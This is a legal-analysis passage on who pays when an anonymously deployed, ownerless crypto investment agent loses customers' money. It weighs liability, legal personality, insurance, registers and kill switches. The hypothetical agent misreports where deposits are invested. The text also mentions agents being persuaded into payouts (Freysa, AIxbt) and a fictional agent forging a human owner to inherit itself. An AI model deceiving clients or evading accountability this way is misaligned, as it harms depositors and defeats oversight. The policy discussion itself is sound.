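Suppose an anonymous person launches an agent that invests other people's cryptocurrency for a fee. The agent uses free software by a well-known programmer, runs a downloadable model and keeps its key behind a seal. This person watches it for a few months and then disappears. A year later, customers have deposited $5 million and the agent has changed its strategy several times. It tells customers their money is in safe loans but puts most of it into one risky token and loses $3 million. The agent's wallet contains $200,000 in fees. Ruth, a customer, has lost $30,000 and wants it back.

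Ruth can't sue the agent, because the law doesn't recognize software as a person. Even Xu (2026), who wants agents to become economic equals of humans, concedes this in *The Agent Economy*. She might argue that the agent is part of an unincorporated association, the theory that worked against Ooki DAO, but such an association needs at least two people who have agreed to join, and here there is only one deployer and a program. The customers hired the agent to invest their money and never agreed to run a business together. Her chances would be better if the agent had issued a token and the holders' votes decided how it invested. But if the agent could ignore the votes, the holders would be much less like Ooki's members.

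Ruth might instead go after the agent's assets. The $200,000 is plainly something a person can own, but a judge who awarded it to the customers couldn't move it without the key. If the fees are in a stablecoin, the issuer could freeze them and perhaps reissue them to the victims, but fees in Ether would probably stay where they are. Ruth would get $2,000 if the whole wallet were divided in proportion to the losses.

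Whether the agent itself is property is a harder question. The Fifth Circuit thought nobody could own Tornado Cash's pools because nobody could keep others out of them. This agent can turn customers away, though no human can make it do so. But its host can switch it off, and anyone who recovered the key could take it over. It therefore seems more like an object that no longer has an owner than one that can't have an owner.

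Hu and Fangting compare such agents to feral animals. The law generally lets a person become the owner of a wild animal by capturing it, and holds the owners of domestic animals responsible for the harm those animals do. By analogy, whoever took control of the agent would become its owner and might be responsible for what it did next. The paper is speculative design, so it has no legal authority. The analogy also doesn't help Ruth, because nobody has to pay for harm done by an ownerless animal.

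Ruth could also argue that somebody was operating the agent. The well-known programmer is easy to find, but he did nothing for this agent and knew nothing about its customers. Even the broad view of money transmitting in Roman Storm's case probably wouldn't cover him. The deployer is a better target, since he chose the agent's purpose and launched it. The Dutch judges who convicted Pertsev held that developers can't rely on a lack of control that they designed, and that reasoning fits the deployer, who sealed away the only key. But Tornado Cash hid the origin of money as its makers intended, whereas this deployer may never have expected the agent to lie.

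Negligence fits the facts better. It was careless to release a program that handles other people's money, can change its own strategy and has no off switch, even if nobody could have predicted this particular loss.

Ruth might not have received a service, because the Fifth Circuit said that a service involves human effort, and nobody has worked on the agent since the deployer left. On a literal reading, investment management is a service when a person does it but not when this agent does the same work. But the judges were interpreting sanctions regulations, so a court applying consumer or investment law needn't adopt their definition. Their reasoning also fits this agent less well, because they saw the pools as tools that people used, whereas the agent chose the investments for its customers.

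Ruth probably has a contract with the man who deployed the agent, rather than with the agent itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to act without a person reviewing each step. The agent is therefore a tool, and the deployer is the other party to the contract. Ruth has good claims against him, but she can't find him.

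### How an agent differs from a fixed contract

An expert can work out what an immutable smart contract will do by reading its code. She can predict much less from an agent's software, because the agent's behavior also depends on the model, its memory and the messages it receives. A court can always examine the conduct of a smart contract's user, but an agent can act on its own initiative, so there may be no user when it makes a trade.

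A court order has no effect on an immutable contract, but an agent that runs on a language model can read the order and might comply. In an experiment called Freysa, an agent guarded a prize fund, and people could get the money only by persuading it to pay. Developers could perhaps design agents to obey orders that carry a court's digital signature. But if the agents could not reliably check the signature, thieves would send forged orders, and the attack on AIxbt shows that a persuasive message can cause large losses.

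### Making deployers pay

Ruth's case is a useful test of the main reform proposals, because a rule that works well against a known deployer may do nothing when the deployer is missing.

| Proposal | If Ruth can find the deployer | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Strict or vicarious liability | She needn't prove that he was careless | She may win a judgment but can't collect it |
| Relaxed foreseeability | He is liable even for unusual harm | No help |
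| Insurance or collateral | She is paid even if he has no money | She is still paid, up to a limit |
| Registration | She knows whom to sue | The register may name someone else responsible |
| Stop function | He can limit the losses | Useful if someone else can trigger it |
| Legal personality | She can sue the agent as well | She can sue the agent for what it has |

Under strict liability, a deployer pays for the harm his agent causes, however careful he was. The usual argument for this is that he chose to release the agent and hoped to benefit, while a victim may be unable to find out what went wrong inside a sealed processor. Qu and colleagues want people who materially enable or benefit from an agent's deployment to remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. One objection is that the rule would burden careful developers most, since they are the easiest to find.

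Vicarious liability would treat the deployer like an employer. The deployer would pay if the agent did something that would be wrongful for a human employee doing the same job. A judge could ask whether a human investment manager who told Ruth the same lie would be liable, without having to decide what the agent "intended". It is hard to decide what counts as part of the job, since almost anything might if the agent's only instruction is to make money.

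A more modest reform would relax the foreseeability requirement in negligence law. The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because people find it hard to foresee what they will do. California's AB 316 stops developers from blaming the AI but still lets them argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under a relaxed rule, a court might ask only whether the deployer should have expected the agent to do some kind of serious damage.

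This would make little difference to Ruth, since anyone can foresee that an investment agent might lose money. It would matter if the same agent broke into a hospital's computers in search of information about a drug company. But if courts treated every possible harm as foreseeable, they would in effect be imposing strict liability.

### Sanctions breaches by an agent

American sanctions law already imposes strict liability, which means the Treasury can impose civil penalties on people who didn't know they were breaking the rules (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026, *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*). If a company lets an agent pay its suppliers and the agent sends $10,000 to a wallet belonging to Iran's central bank, the company may owe a penalty even if no employee saw the payment.

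The Treasury can decide whether to pursue a case, and considers whether the company screened payments, cooperated and reported itself. Criminal charges require knowing or willful conduct, but a company that deliberately avoids screening may count as having known.

Enzer and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, expect the authorities to ask who controlled the payment, who knew about the risk and who benefited. They expect the deployer to be the first target if he funded the wallet, set its limits or profited from the transaction. Companies that provide the wallet or issue the stablecoin could also be liable if they had the power to block the payment. They wrote before the first enforcement action of this kind, so their ranking is a prediction.

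They also expect less liability where code is immutable and beyond its developers' control. Applied to agents, that approach would reward a deployer for sealing away the key and leaving, the incentive Farrell and Schneier worried about in 2022. The law could avoid this by basing liability on the decision to release the agent, so that giving up control later is no defense.

### Insurance, registration and stop functions

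Of the proposals, insurance would help Ruth most. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent could carry insurance or post a bond. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a similar plan called ETHOS, which combines compulsory insurance with a worldwide register of agents and special legal entities for them. An insurer would also have a reason to demand spending limits and an off switch that works before covering an agent.

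However, a $500,000 bond would cover only a sixth of the $3 million loss, and a bond large enough to cover all of it would keep most small developers out of the market. Reckless deployers also won't buy insurance voluntarily. Exchanges and hosts could refuse to deal with uninsured agents, but the rule would then have the same gaps as the other points of control.

Xu proposes that agents stake their reputations instead, because new agents have no assets to post. The blockchain would record how well each agent had performed, and an agent that broke a promise would lose its good reputation. This might discourage small-scale cheating, but it wouldn't compensate Ruth. An agent with an excellent record could also still lose everyone's money.

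A register of agents would let victims find out whom to sue. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil and Al Kafi (2026) propose identifying each agent by its model, behavior and cryptographic identity, then linking its actions to an accountable human. The agents that cause most concern may be difficult to identify by model or behavior, since an agent that changes either will no longer match its entry. Technical standards are also at an early stage, and Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for agents were final.

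Hu and Fangting test a stricter rule by imagining how people and agents would get around it. In their fictional standard, dated 2035, every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a human heir. Criminals have living owners declared dead in order to inherit their agents. The designers add more checks, and eventually an agent invents a human owner, completes the paperwork and inherits itself. The story isn't evidence that such a scheme would fail, but it correctly identifies a weakness of registers, which is that stricter rules make a false identity more valuable.

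Marino and Juels recommend testing agents before release, limiting what they can spend, requiring human signatures for some payments, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents create. These measures are cheaper than compensating victims. However, someone could steal or misuse the key to a kill switch, as with any administrator key, and a deployer who wants an unstoppable agent will leave the switch out.

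A kill switch also doesn't help if the only person who can use it has disappeared. A better default might be an agent that stops taking deposits and returns customers' money unless a human renews its permission every month. Ruth's agent would then have shut down and returned the money soon after the deployer left, long before it lost the $3 million. This wouldn't stop a malicious deployer, but it would protect customers when a deployer dies, loses their keys or gets bored.

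### Should an agent be a legal person?

Some proposals would let victims sue the agent itself. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality that functions much like a company's and doesn't include human rights. A court could then fine the agent, order it to stop or require it to carry insurance. Hu and Rong mention a related idea, the "Algorithmic Corporation" of Arbel and colleagues.

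The main danger is that deployers would use the agent to avoid liability. A person could launch a risky agent with $1,000, collect its profits for a year and tell the victims to sue the agent. Qu and colleagues recognize this problem and prefer rules that let the authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while the people who enabled or benefited from it remain liable.

Legal personality would make Ruth's lawsuit simpler, since she could name the agent as the defendant and serve it by sending it a message. But she could recover no more than her share of the $200,000 in its wallet, and if the agent ignored the judgment, she would still need a stablecoin issuer or someone else who could move the money.
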